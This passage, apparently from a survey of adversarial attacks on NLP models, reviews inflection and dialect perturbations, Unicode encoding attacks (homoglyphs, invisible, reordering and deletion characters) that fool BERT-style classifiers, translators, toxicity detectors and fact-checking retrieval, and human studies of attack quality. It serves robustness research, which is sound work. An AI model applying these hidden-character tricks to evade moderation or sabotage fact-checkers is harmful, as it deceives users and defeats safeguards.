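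In their encoding experiments, Tan and colleagues trained BERT on text in which each inflected noun, verb or adjective appeared as its base form, followed by a symbol for its inflection. Accuracy on unaltered MNLI pairs was 83.01%, and it was 82.28% when they replaced all these symbols with a single meaningless one. This is some indirect evidence that BERT needs the exact inflection for very few of the pairs.

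The result is weaker evidence about number than about tense. Uninflected words had no symbol, so even a meaningless symbol would usually distinguish a plural noun from a singular one. The result is also an average over ordinary sentence pairs, whereas MORPHEUS picks whichever inflection raises the loss most. If a change of tense would make the original label wrong, a good classifier's loss should rise sharply, so the search may favour such changes. On answerable SQuAD questions, the meaningless symbol had a larger effect, lowering F1 from 74.50 to 68.85, although the score over all questions hardly changed.

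The part-of-speech rule helps prevent some changes in meaning. Tan and colleagues found that without it, models lost about another 10% of their original question-answering score, and attributed the difference to changes in meaning and in the expected answer. The rule can't prevent changes in tense or number, because "worked" and "works" are both verbs.

### Searching for errors and making them

MORPHEUS was meant to represent people who inflect words differently, but it chooses inflections based on the target model. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reproduce the errors of real learners and that some of its samples are unrealistic. The altered question about the suspended team drops "-ed" from "scheduled" but adds it to "return", and someone who tends to leave out "-ed" would be unlikely to do both. Dialects are even more regular, and a speaker who says "The folks was there"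 is following a pattern.

A low score under MORPHEUS therefore shows that damaging combinations of inflections exist, but not how often a speaker would produce one. *BLiSS 1.0* (2025), a benchmark for language models, pairs real learners' errors with artificial ones placed elsewhere in the sentence to test whether a model reacts differently to the two.

In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) tested four translation models on speeches from the European Parliament. In one experiment, they changed a single noun from singular to plural or the reverse in each sentence where this was possible. In another, they used MORPHEUS to run a worst-case search. The table shows how many points each model lost on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality that agrees with human judgments better than BLEU does.

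| Model | English–Spanish: one wrong number | English–Spanish: MORPHEUS | French–Spanish: one wrong number | French–Spanish: MORPHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 0.97 | 4.25 | 0.60 | 3.55 |
| M2M100 | 0.88 | 4.18 | 0.59 | 4.35 |
| mBART | 0.79 | 3.69 | 0.31 | 5.06 |
| NLLB | 0.66 | 3.40 | 0.48 | 2.81 |

In English-to-Spanish translation, MORPHEUS lowered each model's score by four to five times as much as one wrong noun did. The comparison is rough, because the models' scores on unaltered text differ between the two experiments. MORPHEUS can also change several words in a sentence, so each of its errors may do no more harm than the single wrong noun.

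Issam and colleagues then examined what happens to a wrong word inside the models. They trained small classifiers to spot it from the vectors in each layer of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the source sentence. The classifiers generally improved over the first half of the layers. Meanwhile, the wrong word's vector tended to move closer to the correct form's vector. The researchers conclude that the encoder first detects an error, then corrects it. The correction is incomplete in the standard models, but further training on sentences with errors makes it much more thorough.

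### Dialects and large language models

Work on dialect in 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved from searching for worst-case changes to testing patterns that speakers are known to use. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a program that applies documented grammar rules to rewrite multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English. They tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, and report accuracy losses of up to about 20 percentage points.

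The largest losses come from counting only the questions that a model answered correctly in standard English. This leaves out wrong answers that become right, so any changed answer is a loss. By this measure, GPT-4o mini lost 7.7 points on African American English versions of questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 2.3 when Pan and colleagues counted all the rewritten questions.

They also applied grammatical rules one at a time, which makes it possible to separate inflection from other dialect features. The table shows some of the rules that had a statistically significant effect, averaged over models and datasets.

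| Rule | Example or description | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "It" for "there" | "is it a difference between" | −3.11 |
| "Y'all" for "you" | "can y'all drive" | −1.26 |
| Missing "be" before a noun phrase | "Alpha emission a type of what?" | −0.96 |
| Wider use of "-ing" forms | "be" with an "-ing" verb where standard English would not use it | −0.33 |
| Plural for a standard singular | nouns that standard English does not count | −0.29 |
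| Missing plural ending | on nouns for things other than people | −0.27 |

The inflectional rules had the smallest effects here. Leaving off plural endings lowered scores by about a quarter of a point, less than a tenth of the drop from using "it" for "there". In a separate statistical analysis of the dialect questions, changes to tense and aspect lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 15%, and changes to verb forms by about 10%. Changes to agreement also lowered the odds, but that category includes using "it" for "there" and leaving out forms of "be", so not all of the effect comes from inflection.

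Small effects can add up when several rules apply to the same question. In one test with Singaporean English, three rules that had little to do with inflection lowered performance by 2.00 points together, while their separate effects totaled 1.21. Pan and colleagues also cite research that found larger losses on African American English written by people than on text from the rule-based program. The models in their own tests are small and old by 2026 standards, and they caution that newer or larger models may behave differently.

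Later studies also suggest that inflection isn't the main difficulty. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters favoured standard continuations even after text in African American English. The strongest trigger was double negation, as in "ain't nobody". In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning recognised five grammatical features of the dialect in real conversations with an F1 score of 0.91 out of 1, beating a BERT model trained for the task. However, skill at recognising the features did not reliably carry over to using them in replies.

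Large language models may also overlook grammatical errors. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that models that translated well performed close to chance when judging whether a sentence was grammatical, usually because they accepted ungrammatical ones. This tolerance might make a learner's inflection errors less disruptive, but the benchmark did not test whether the models still answered questions correctly when the questions contained such errors.

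### Languages with more inflection

In French, articles and adjectives usually change with the noun. "Les petites maisons" marks the plural on all three words, while "the small houses" marks it only on the noun. If a French noun has the wrong number, the words around it usually still show which number the writer meant. So Issam and colleagues' classifiers were much better at spotting nouns with the wrong number in French, with a maximum F1 of 0.84 compared with 0.48 in English. All four translation models also lost less quality from a single wrong noun number when translating into Spanish from French than from English.

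MORPHEUS lowered scores about as much in French as in English, by an average of 3.9 points in both. One possible reason is that it can change adjectives and verbs as well as nouns, and so remove some of the clues that would reveal a single error.

MORPHEUS's search would be far harder in a language such as Tamil. According to *Improving the Performance of Neural Machine Translation Involving Morphologically Rich Languages* (2016), a Tamil verb has at least 30,000 inflected forms and a noun about 5,000. MORPHEUS queries the target model with every form of a word, so a single verb could take 30,000 queries, compared with 17 for all the alternative forms in the question about the suspended team. A tester would first have to select a small number of forms, just as attacks based on masked language models select a small number of words from their vocabularies. The tester would also have to take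 more care to preserve meaning, because each Tamil suffix adds a specific piece of information, and keeping the root would preserve less of what the writer said.

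## Changing the character encoding beneath the visible text

A careful reader can spot a substituted word or a wrong ending but may be unable to see a change to the encoding. Computers store text as code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. A rendering program uses a font to display these as shapes, which people read. A language model's tokeniser processes the code points themselves, including those with no visible shape.

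Different code points can produce the same shape. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "a" look alike in most fonts, but Unicode treats them as separate characters. If $R(x)$ is the image of a text on the screen and $T(x)$ its sequence of tokens, an encoding change produces a text $x'$ for which

$$R(x') = R(x), \qquad T(x') \neq T(x).$$

If two texts render as identical images, a human reader gives them the same label, so the condition on human labels holds automatically. With other attacks, this can be confirmed only by asking judges. The usual similarity score is of little use here because the encoder that computes it also has a tokeniser, so the score may drop even though a reader sees no difference.

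### One word from screen to label

In the earlier example, a classifier gave "A warm and funny film" a 0.96 probability of being positive. Suppose an attacker replaces one letter of "funny" with a lookalike from another alphabet.

1. On the screen, the sentence looks the same as before.
2. In the stored text, "funny" still has five code points, but one of them is different.
3. BERT's tokeniser no longer finds "funny" in its vocabulary. If it has no smaller piece with the foreign letter either, the whole word becomes "unknown".
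4. The classifier receives "A warm and (unknown) film", and the probability of "positive" falls to about 0.62, as it did when the ranking program hid the word.

The probabilities are invented, as before. If "warm" also became unknown, the classifier would have only "a", "and" and "film" to go on.

The importance score suits this kind of change better than it suits word replacement, because here the classifier really does lose the word.

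### The four classes

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) divided encoding changes into four classes. The table gives a schematic example of each using the word "funny", which looks the same on screen in every row.

| Class | What the stored text contains | What the model may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | "fun", a character with no shape, "ny" | two fragments with an unknown token between them |
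| Homoglyph | "funny" with one letter from another alphabet | an unknown token, or rare pieces |
| Reordering | the letters in another order, with controls that display them correctly | pieces of a scrambled word |
| Deletion | "funny" with an extra letter, and a control that erases it on the screen | pieces of a misspelt word |

All four rely on Unicode features that have ordinary uses. Some invisible characters control how neighbouring letters join or where a line may break. Direction controls let English, which runs left to right, share a line with Arabic or Hebrew, which run right to left. Deletion controls such as the backspace date from older character codes.

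An invisible character between two words adds meaningless input, and one inside a word can also split it into other words. Boucher and colleagues show this with the sentence "And I think about my father", which a model translated perfectly into French. With one invisible character after the first letter of "about", the translation contained "un bout de course". With two invisible characters, one of which split "father" into "fat" and "her", it contained "ma masse adipeuse", or "my fatty mass". The BLEU score fell from 100 to 19.3 with one character and 12.4 with two.

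### What Boucher and colleagues tested

Boucher and colleagues tested the four classes on five tasks, using five open-source models and three commercial services. They allowed zero to five changes per text. One change was one invisible character, one homoglyph, one swap of neighbouring characters, or one extra character with the control character that deletes it. A swap requires ten stored characters and a deletion requires two, so the same limit allows different amounts of hidden material.

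The search used differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithms described earlier. It starts with a set of random placements for the changes, combines them over several rounds, and keeps a new placement if it degrades the target model's output at least as much as the old one. The search needs access only to that output. The published description implies a few hundred queries per text, similar to BERT-ATTACK on reviews.

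The table gives the main classification results. In the targeted tests, the program had to produce a particular label chosen in advance.

| Task | Target model | Texts | Highest reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM's open-source classifier | 250 | performance down by up to 75% |
| MNLI, targeted | RoBERTa | 100 | 80.0% success |
| Finding names in text, targeted | BERT | 500 | 90.2% success |
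| Recognising emotions, targeted | DistilBERT, a smaller BERT | 500 | 79.2% success |

The success rates for targeted attacks look higher than they should. For MNLI, the researchers targeted each of the three labels in turn, including the correct one, so about a third of the attempts would succeed without any change to the text. If the attempts aimed at the correct label always succeeded, the success rate for the two wrong labels was about 70%. In the name-finding task, an attack counted as successful if one token received the target label, so an unaltered sentence that already mentioned a person could count as a success for "person".

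In a separate untargeted test on 500 MNLI pairs, a single encoding change lowered RoBERTa's accuracy considerably. With up to ten changes, the encoding attacks were about as successful as PWWS and four other earlier attacks that make visible changes.

The targeted attack on MNLI succeeded almost as often when the program received only the model's label (79.6%) as when it received the probabilities (80.0%). Attacks that replace words usually depend much more on these probabilities. A likely reason is that most synonyms do little damage, so the program needs the probabilities to find the few that matter, whereas almost any encoding change damages the word it touches.

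Translation models were vulnerable too. In a test on 500 English sentences, a Facebook model's French translations got worse as the number of changes rose. The researchers could afford to test only 20 sentences on each of Google's and Microsoft's commercial translators, but samples made for one service also worked on the other. Some changes also slowed the Facebook model down, and reordering generally slowed it the most.

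Invisible characters had no effect on the toxicity, name-finding and emotion models in the table. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models either had such characters in their training data or, more probably, have tokenisers that ignore them. The second explanation fits the other results well, because discarding an invisible character restores the original word, while discarding a direction control leaves the letters in the wrong order and discarding a deletion control leaves the extra letter in the word. Reordering and deletion can therefore work on a model that invisible characters don't affect.

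### Hiding evidence from a fact-checking system

Because a search system compares stored characters, an encoding change can also keep it from finding a text that people can read easily. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022), in *Fact-Saboteurs*, studied this effect on automated fact-checking. They used FEVER, a collection of more than 185,000 claims to check against Wikipedia. A system first retrieves up to five sentences of evidence, then decides whether they support the claim, refute it or don't give enough information.

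The researchers altered only the evidence, not the claims. They changed up to five evidence sentences per claim, with at most five encoding changes in each. They chose the changes by attacking a BERT classifier trained on pairs of claims and evidence sentences, then tested the altered evidence on a system with a different design, so the results measure how well the attack transfers. The table compares encoding changes with synonyms from word vectors and with BERT-ATTACK.

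| Change to the evidence | Accuracy on supported claims | Accuracy on refuted claims | Altered sentences retrieved | Changed answers that became "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% | – | – |
| Synonyms | 68.9% | 65.4% | 42.1% | 73.6% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 50.7% | 59.7% | 30.3% | 69.3% |
| Homoglyphs | 39.6% | 50.3% | 55.2% | 83.6% |
| Reordering | 37.8% | 49.5% | 55.1% | 81.8% |
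| Deletion | 38.9% | 49.7% | 60.5% | 79.4% |

The encoding changes lowered accuracy the most, although the system still retrieved more than half of the altered sentences. BERT-ATTACK's sentences were harder to retrieve but lowered accuracy less. Much of the damage from encoding changes therefore probably occurred in the second step, when the system had the right sentence but could no longer recognize its key names and verbs. Most of the changed answers became "not enough information", as one would expect if the evidence were missing.

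Altering one sentence per claim was nearly as effective as altering up to five. Overall accuracy on supported and refuted claims fell from about 80% to 53.7% with one altered sentence and to 45.0% with up to five. The difference is probably small because FEVER claims often depend on very little evidence.

For the attack to work, the altered sentence had to replace the original, because the system could still find and use the original if it stayed in the collection. A person who opened the altered page would see the evidence intact, whereas BERT-ATTACK might have changed the facts.

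### Changes that readers notice

Misspellings, swapped letters and digits used as letters also change the tokens, but readers can see them. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) is an early and systematic study of visible lookalikes. Their program, VIPER, replaces each character in a text, with a fixed probability $p$, by a visually similar one. Unlike the searches described so far, it never queries the target model.

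VIPER replaces letters with lookalikes from different sets. The easiest set to read contains letters with a mark added above or below, such as "ĉ" for "c". A harder set contains characters whose official Unicode descriptions name the same letter, and some of these look quite different from the original.

Eger and colleagues asked six people to write down the original sentences from altered text. Even with 80% of the characters replaced, people recovered at least 93% of the characters on average. In the easiest condition, they recovered 75% of sentences perfectly, compared with 72.5% when copying unaltered text, but they got slightly more characters wrong. This may be because more of the altered sentences happened to contain quotation marks, which people often copied wrongly.

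The models did much worse. Three programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on fell below 60% of their normal scores when VIPER replaced 40% of the characters. A model that converts spelling to pronunciation lost 40% of its performance with only 10% replaced. Classifiers of toxic comments were the most robust, losing 30% only when VIPER replaced 90% of the characters. However, guessing scores about half the maximum on the measure used for that task, so the loss is more serious than it looks.

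Human readers found small added marks much easier to read than the harder lookalikes, but the models' scores fell by almost the same amount with both. If a model has no information about a character's shape, nothing in its input marks "ĉ" as closer to "c" than any other unfamiliar character.

Most readers can still understand VIPER's texts, but nobody would mistake them for unaltered text. Eger and colleagues mention that they could have used visually identical letters from other alphabets. Boucher's group later tested this class of characters, called homoglyphs.

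### Vocabulary, normalisation and rendering

The same altered text can harm one model badly and another not at all, partly because their vocabularies differ. A system may drop an item outside its vocabulary or replace it with an "unknown" token, as Pajola and Conti (2021) explain in *Fall of Giants*. Replacement can merge words that a reader easily tells apart. If neither name in "Liam meets Noel" is in the vocabulary, the model receives "unknown meets unknown". In Pajola and Conti's tests, invisible characters affected 11 of 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 8 of them strongly.

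Many newer tokenisers don't need an "unknown" token. Unicode text can be stored as a series of bytes, each with one of 256 possible values. A tokeniser with "byte fallback" has all 256 values in its vocabulary and uses them to spell out any character that has no entry of its own. This preserves the information that a strange character is present, but the model may rarely have seen the resulting tokens inside an ordinary word.

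Invisible characters therefore usually reach current models. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), which uses them as a watermark, measured how many extra tokens they produce. For most of the tokenisers tested, about 22% of the insertions added one token, while others added none or four, so a single invisible character can take up as much of a model's input as several words.

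Normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before tokenisation, can undo some of these changes. Unicode's normal forms merge different encodings of the same character, such as "é" stored as one code point or as "e" followed by an accent. They don't merge the Latin and Cyrillic "a", because these are different letters. A tokeniser that strips accents would turn VIPER's "ĉ" back into "c" but leave the Cyrillic "a" unchanged. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) lists lookalike characters among the attacks that exploit weaknesses in tokenisation rules and preprocessing.

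Rendering determines whether the change stays hidden. A homoglyph that is hard to notice in one font may be obvious in another, and a font may display a normally invisible character. If a font has no shape for a character, most programs show a box or a question mark. Boucher and colleagues judged visibility using a single font with wide Unicode coverage. Reordering doesn't depend on the font, but programs sometimes apply the rules for text direction differently. Deletion is less practical because most systems omit the erased text when someone copies a passage. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found, however, that text messages with invisible characters or homoglyphs looked the same on Android and iOS phones.

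### Current tokenisers and models

Comparing existing models can't show how much the tokeniser matters, because they also differ in their training data and design. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers. Each had about a billion parameters, not counting those that represent tokens, and trained on 100 billion tokens in five languages. The researchers then tested the models on altered versions of simple questions that most of them could answer. Native speakers made the alterations, which included replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one.

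The two most robust tokenisers were ByT5, which has only 259 vocabulary entries and represents all text as bytes, and TokenMonster, which looks ahead and can revise how it splits a text. A large vocabulary was evidently not enough for robustness, since some of the less robust tokenisers had more than 250,000 entries. All 14 models had trouble with special Unicode formatting, such as letters enclosed in circles. The robustness ranking covers many kinds of change, including spelling errors, so it is only indirect evidence about homoglyphs.

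Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser's design matters more for robustness than the model's size. Results from larger models suggest that size matters too, at least when the changes are severe. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible characters after every visible character in school mathematics problems, aiming to discourage cheating in online exams.

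They also gave models the unaltered problems with every character as a separate token. This measured the effect of breaking words into single letters without the meaningless tokens that the insertions add between the letters.

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Accuracy with one token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
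| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

Larger models performed well on text split into single characters, even though such text is rare in their training data. The tokens added by invisible characters did much more harm. Without its step-by-step "thinking" mode, Qwen3-30B scored 94.1% on normal text, 91.4% with one token per character, 43.4% with one invisible character after each visible one, and 4.7% with two. Broken words, which greatly affect BERT, thus account for only a small part of the damage to this model.

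Some other models did far better. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5% with one invisible character after each visible one, and it still solved 70.6% of the problems with three after each. Llama models, however, could hardly handle the altered text. The tokeniser can't explain all of these differences, because larger models also did better than smaller ones in the same family, and models in a family normally share a tokeniser.

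Some models recovered the text by rewriting it. Qwen3-30B began 67.3% of its answers with a cleaned-up version of the problem, which often contained mistakes, while Llama 3.1 70B did so in only 5%. When Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to remove the noise first, its accuracy without thinking mode rose from 43.4% to 66.0%. It wrote whole words or parts of words instead of copying the text letter by letter, which suggests that it had recognised the words before rewriting them.

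These results are hard to compare with the earlier ones on classifiers. Zhuo and colleagues altered every character, whereas Boucher's group made at most five changes in most tests and searched for the most damaging positions. A large model that can handle heavy noise may well be unaffected by five stray characters, but a single homoglyph in the wrong place can still cause an error. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular language models recognise many lookalikes and restore the original character, but that most of the models failed on one version of the digit "7" that people can read easily. Misreading a digit in a mathematics problem can change the answer, while a film review usually has other words that point to the right label.

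## Whether altered text keeps its meaning and reads naturally

A lookalike letter leaves a sentence looking the same on the screen, but a new word or ending may bother readers for several reasons. Papers often merge these into one claim about quality. It helps to ask four separate questions: whether the altered text is grammatical, whether a person could plausibly have written it, whether it means the same as the original, and whether a reader would give it the same label. The answers can differ for a single text.

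| Altered text | Grammatical | Plausible | Same meaning | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food were good | no | yes, from a learner | yes | yes |
| The nutriment was good | yes | hardly | yes | yes |
| The drinks were good | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The food was bad | yes | yes | no | no |

Only "The food was bad" fails the condition on human labels. How much the other faults matter depends on how the text is used. Morris and colleagues note that a plagiarised paper has to be grammatical, whereas people who download an illegally copied document know that someone has altered it and don't mind as long as it keeps its meaning.

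### Who judged what

Designers of attacks have usually asked only a few people to judge the altered text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* lists 15 attack papers, of which three had no human evaluation and only one had more than 20 participants. The table below covers the designers' own studies of BAE, BERT-ATTACK, CLARE and MORPHEUS, followed by two independent re-examinations.

| Study | Attacks | Texts | Judges |
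|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | BAE, TextFooler | 100 from each of three sets of reviews, plus altered versions | 3 |
| Li and colleagues | BERT-ATTACK | 100 original and 100 altered, from each of IMDB and MNLI | 3 |
| Li and colleagues | CLARE, TextFooler | 300 AG News items that both attacks had altered | 5 per item |
| Tan and colleagues | MORPHEUS | 130 altered texts from each of two datasets | 3 per text |
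| Morris and colleagues | TextFooler, a genetic attack | 100 altered texts per attack and dataset | 10 per text |
| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | nine, including BAE, BERT-ATTACK, CLARE and TextFooler | over 3,000 reviews of up to 50 words | 378 in total |

The last study is the broadest. The researchers used *TextAttack* to fool classifiers of film and service reviews, and showed each participant five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals. Participants labelled the sentiment of each text, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether they thought a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts beside their originals.

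### Grammar and plausibility

Garg and Ramakrishnan had judges rate the "naturalness" of each text from 1 ("sure adversarial sample") to 5 ("sure original sample"), based on its grammar and how likely it was to come from the original data. The judges first read 50 unaltered samples to get a sense of the data. On one dataset, BAE's replacements scored 3.91, TextFooler's 3.17 and the originals 4.26. On another, the scores were 3.89, 3.41 and 4.35. BAE's replacements therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between TextFooler and unaltered text on the first dataset, and about half on the second.

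CLARE's judges compared two altered versions of the same news item. For fluency and grammar, they preferred CLARE's version 42.5% of the time and TextFooler's 8.9% of the time, and chose the neutral option, "equally bad/good", the other 48.6% of the time. This is good evidence that CLARE's texts read better than TextFooler's, but not that they read well. BERT-ATTACK's judges also rated the originals. The average grammar score fell from 4.0 out of 5 for the originals to 3.6 for the altered texts on MNLI, and from 3.9 to 3.7 on IMDB.

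The attacks look worse when people try to pick out the altered texts. Morris and colleagues mixed TextFooler's short film reviews with unaltered ones, and judges identified 57% of the altered texts while wrongly suspecting 19% of the originals. In the larger survey, people suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts and 21.4% of the originals. The two sets of results are close even though different researchers recruited different judges. The rates for the attacks that use masked language models were 50.6% for BAE, 55.9% for CLARE and 63.9% for BERT-ATTACK. BAE and CLARE thus kept some of their advantage over TextFooler, but BERT-ATTACK had none.

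These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because participants knew that a program might have altered the text. The researchers also chose texts evenly across modification rates of up to 40%, and suspicion increased with the number of changed words. BERT-ATTACK changes only about 4% of the words in a long review, which a reader may well miss. Even when survey participants knew exactly how many words the program had changed, they found only about half of them.

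The survey's grammar results are puzzling because the ranking of CLARE and BERT-ATTACK reversed when people could see the original texts. According to the paper, people who saw an altered text by itself found errors most often in CLARE's texts (53.8%) and least often in BERT-ATTACK's (23.7%). When they saw the altered texts beside the originals, they found new errors in 16.4% of CLARE's texts and 55.4% of BERT-ATTACK's. The paper also reports that people saw more errors in texts they took for human writing, and concludes that grammar doesn't help explain why people find a text suspicious.

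The researchers may have counted some of the answers backwards. The question in their printed questionnaire is "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means that the text has no errors. If they treated "yes" as a report of errors, both oddities disappear. CLARE's texts would then be the most grammatical in both tests, and people would have suspected more of the texts they found ungrammatical (73.0%) than of those they found grammatical (44.6%). The side-by-side question doesn't have this problem because it was directly about new errors, which people found in 40.6% of the altered texts overall.

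Clarity was even more strongly related to suspicion. People thought a computer had altered 86.8% of the texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

### Whether the meaning survives

The wording of the question affects how judges rate altered text. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things. They therefore asked judges whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed as the minimum for a valid sample. Agreement among the judges was limited, with only about five of the ten giving the most common answer on average.

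BERT-ATTACK's scores for meaning are harder to interpret. The altered texts scored 3.7 on MNLI and 3.9 on IMDB, slightly below the originals' 3.9 and 4.1. But an original compared with itself should have scored 5, so the judges were probably rating how much sense each text made. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the attack changed the meaning.

CLARE's judges compared meanings and found CLARE's version closer to the original in 56.1% of cases and TextFooler's closer in 15.8%, but they had instructions to ignore differences in names and numbers. In one baseball report, CLARE changed "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT", and the classifier's label changed from sport to world news. Under those instructions, the judges would have had to overlook the change of city. TextFooler alters names too, so the instruction doesn't clearly favour either attack. However, most of CLARE's replacements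 in news items were nouns, so the instruction excludes a common kind of change in meaning from the test.

The survey found the reverse order. On a scale from 1 (meaning not preserved) to 4 (preserved), people gave CLARE and BAE 1.7 each, BERT-ATTACK 2.07 and TextFooler 2.47. The type of text probably explains part of the difference. Reviews have more words that a masked language model could replace with an antonym, a mistake that TextFooler's word vectors largely avoid. News items have more names, which CLARE's judges had to ignore.

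MORPHEUS did better, as expected of an attack that keeps the root of every word. Tan and colleagues tested only samples that lowered the F1 score by more than 50 points or the BLEU score by more than 15. US native speakers rated 84% of the altered questions and 89% of the altered translation sentences at least "somewhat likely" to mean the same as the originals.

### Whether people still give the same label

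The table shows how often people chose the correct label. The middle column comes from the studies by Garg and Ramakrishnan and by the two groups of Li and colleagues. Two arrows in a cell stand for two datasets. In the survey, people labelled 88.8% of the originals correctly.

| Attack | Designers' studies: originals → altered | Survey: altered |
|---|---|---|
| BAE, replacement | 95.7% → 85.2%; 90.3% → 84.3% | 55.4% |
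| BERT-ATTACK | IMDB: 91% → 85%; MNLI: 90% → 70% | 71.1% |
| CLARE | AG News: 71% → 68.0% | 55.4% |
| TextFooler | BAE's study: 95.7% → 79.1%; 90.3% → 83.1% | 85.9% |

On IMDB, BERT-ATTACK's result is a difference of six reviews out of 100, which could easily be chance. The reviews were also long, so most of the words that revealed the reviewer's opinion were still there. The 20-point drop on MNLI is much clearer. Li and colleagues explain that the two sentences in a pair originally share many words, and that changing these makes the pair harder for people to judge. This may be true, but it still leaves the correct labels of the altered pairs in doubt.

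The labelling test used to evaluate CLARE could hardly have detected a change in meaning. People labelled CLARE's texts correctly almost as often as the originals, while TextFooler's news items scored 70.1%, and the margins of error overlap. But people agreed with the official label on only 71% of the unaltered items, partly because categories such as business and technology overlap. Topic labels also tend to stay correct even when a text's meaning is reversed.

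Reviews are a stricter test, and people in the survey labelled the reviews altered by CLARE and BAE correctly only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. The judges in Lei and colleagues' comparison with PLAT were about as critical of CLARE's Yelp samples. In one of CLARE's published examples, a reviewer wrote that a staff member's inexperience "did not impact our service at all". CLARE changed "impact" to "enhance", which makes the reassurance read more like a complaint.

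The result for BAE is harder to reconcile with the study by its designers, Garg and Ramakrishnan, in which people labelled BAE's texts correctly slightly more often than TextFooler's. Garg and Ramakrishnan removed antonyms in sentiment tasks, and if the survey's version of BAE did not, that would explain much of the gap. BERT-ATTACK's 71.1% may be too low for the same reason, since the survey used *TextAttack*'s version, which lacks the antonym filter.

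Across all nine attacks, people gave 28.1% of the altered texts the wrong label, but they also mislabelled 11.2% of the originals. The difference, about 17 percentage points, is a better estimate of the harm done by the attacks than the raw 28.1%. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on this difference, so limiting the modification rate may do little to protect the label, since one well-chosen word can reverse the meaning of a short review.

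The attacks that preserved labels best were often easy to spot, and BAE, whose texts looked least suspicious among the three attacks based on masked models, preserved labels poorly. People took only about 40% of all the altered texts for human writing, so at most about 40% can have both kept their label and passed as human. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which also combined human judgments with automatic measures, likewise found that most attacks fooled their target models but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the label.

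### What happens when the attack has to meet human standards

Morris and colleagues also tried to repair TextFooler without changing its search method. They asked people to rate whether pairs of words and pairs of passages had the same meaning, and looked for the similarity scores at which the average answer was yes. Based on these ratings, they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the old and new texts. They also rejected any change that caused a new error according to LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker.

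The average rating for preserved meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three sets of reviews. Judges also correctly distinguished altered from unaltered texts less often, 58.8% of the time instead of 69.2% (guessing would give 50%). But the attack's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset, from 85–95% to 5–15%.

A strict threshold also rejects good substitutes that happen to have low scores, and a program with a better measure of meaning might find more valid samples, so the result does not show that seven out of ten earlier successes were invalid. Still, it suggests that much of TextFooler's success depended on changes that people would not accept. When Morris and colleagues removed the word-similarity threshold, success rose to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar check raised it by less than two points, so choosing words with nearly the same meaning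 was the main difficulty.

### Why the rater's background matters

Tan and colleagues recruited two groups of judges for MORPHEUS: US native speakers selected with a survey and a fluency test, and an unrestricted group of online workers. Both groups said who could have written each altered text. The table gives their answers for the SQuAD questions.

| Judgment | US native speakers | Unrestricted group |
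|---|---|---|
| A native speaker could have written it | 11.58% | 22.82% |
| An experienced second-language speaker | 42.82% | 53.58% |
| A beginner | 31.79% | 17.17% |
| No human | 13.84% | 6.41% |

US native speakers were twice as likely to judge a question non-human and twice as likely to reject an altered translation sentence (8.71% compared with 4.35%). Changes from "is" or "are" to "am" or "been" accounted for 48% of the implausible samples.

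Tan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People who speak English as a second language may recognise errors that speakers of their own first language make. They may also be less confident that a sentence is wrong, and more forgiving of unfamiliar errors because they know learners make many kinds. Tan and colleagues don't report how many of the unrestricted group were non-native speakers, so these explanations remain hypotheses.

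English learners and dialect speakers, whom MORPHEUS was meant to represent, would be the best judges of its samples. The answer options also make dialect hard to judge, because a speaker of African American Vernacular English is a native speaker, but a judge who expects standard grammar may attribute their sentence to a learner. Tan and colleagues do not report ratings for unaltered questions, so it is unclear how many of those the judges would have called non-human.

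The larger survey also found that language skill affected some judgements. People with professional proficiency in English recognised altered texts best, at 64.6%, compared with 54.8% and 57.0% in the other two groups, who had limited or native proficiency. Native speakers rated the preservation of meaning lower than people with limited proficiency did, but proficiency did not affect how people labelled the texts. The judges' proficiency therefore matters less when a researcher only wants to know whether the correct label has changed than when the researcher wants to know whether the text sounds natural.

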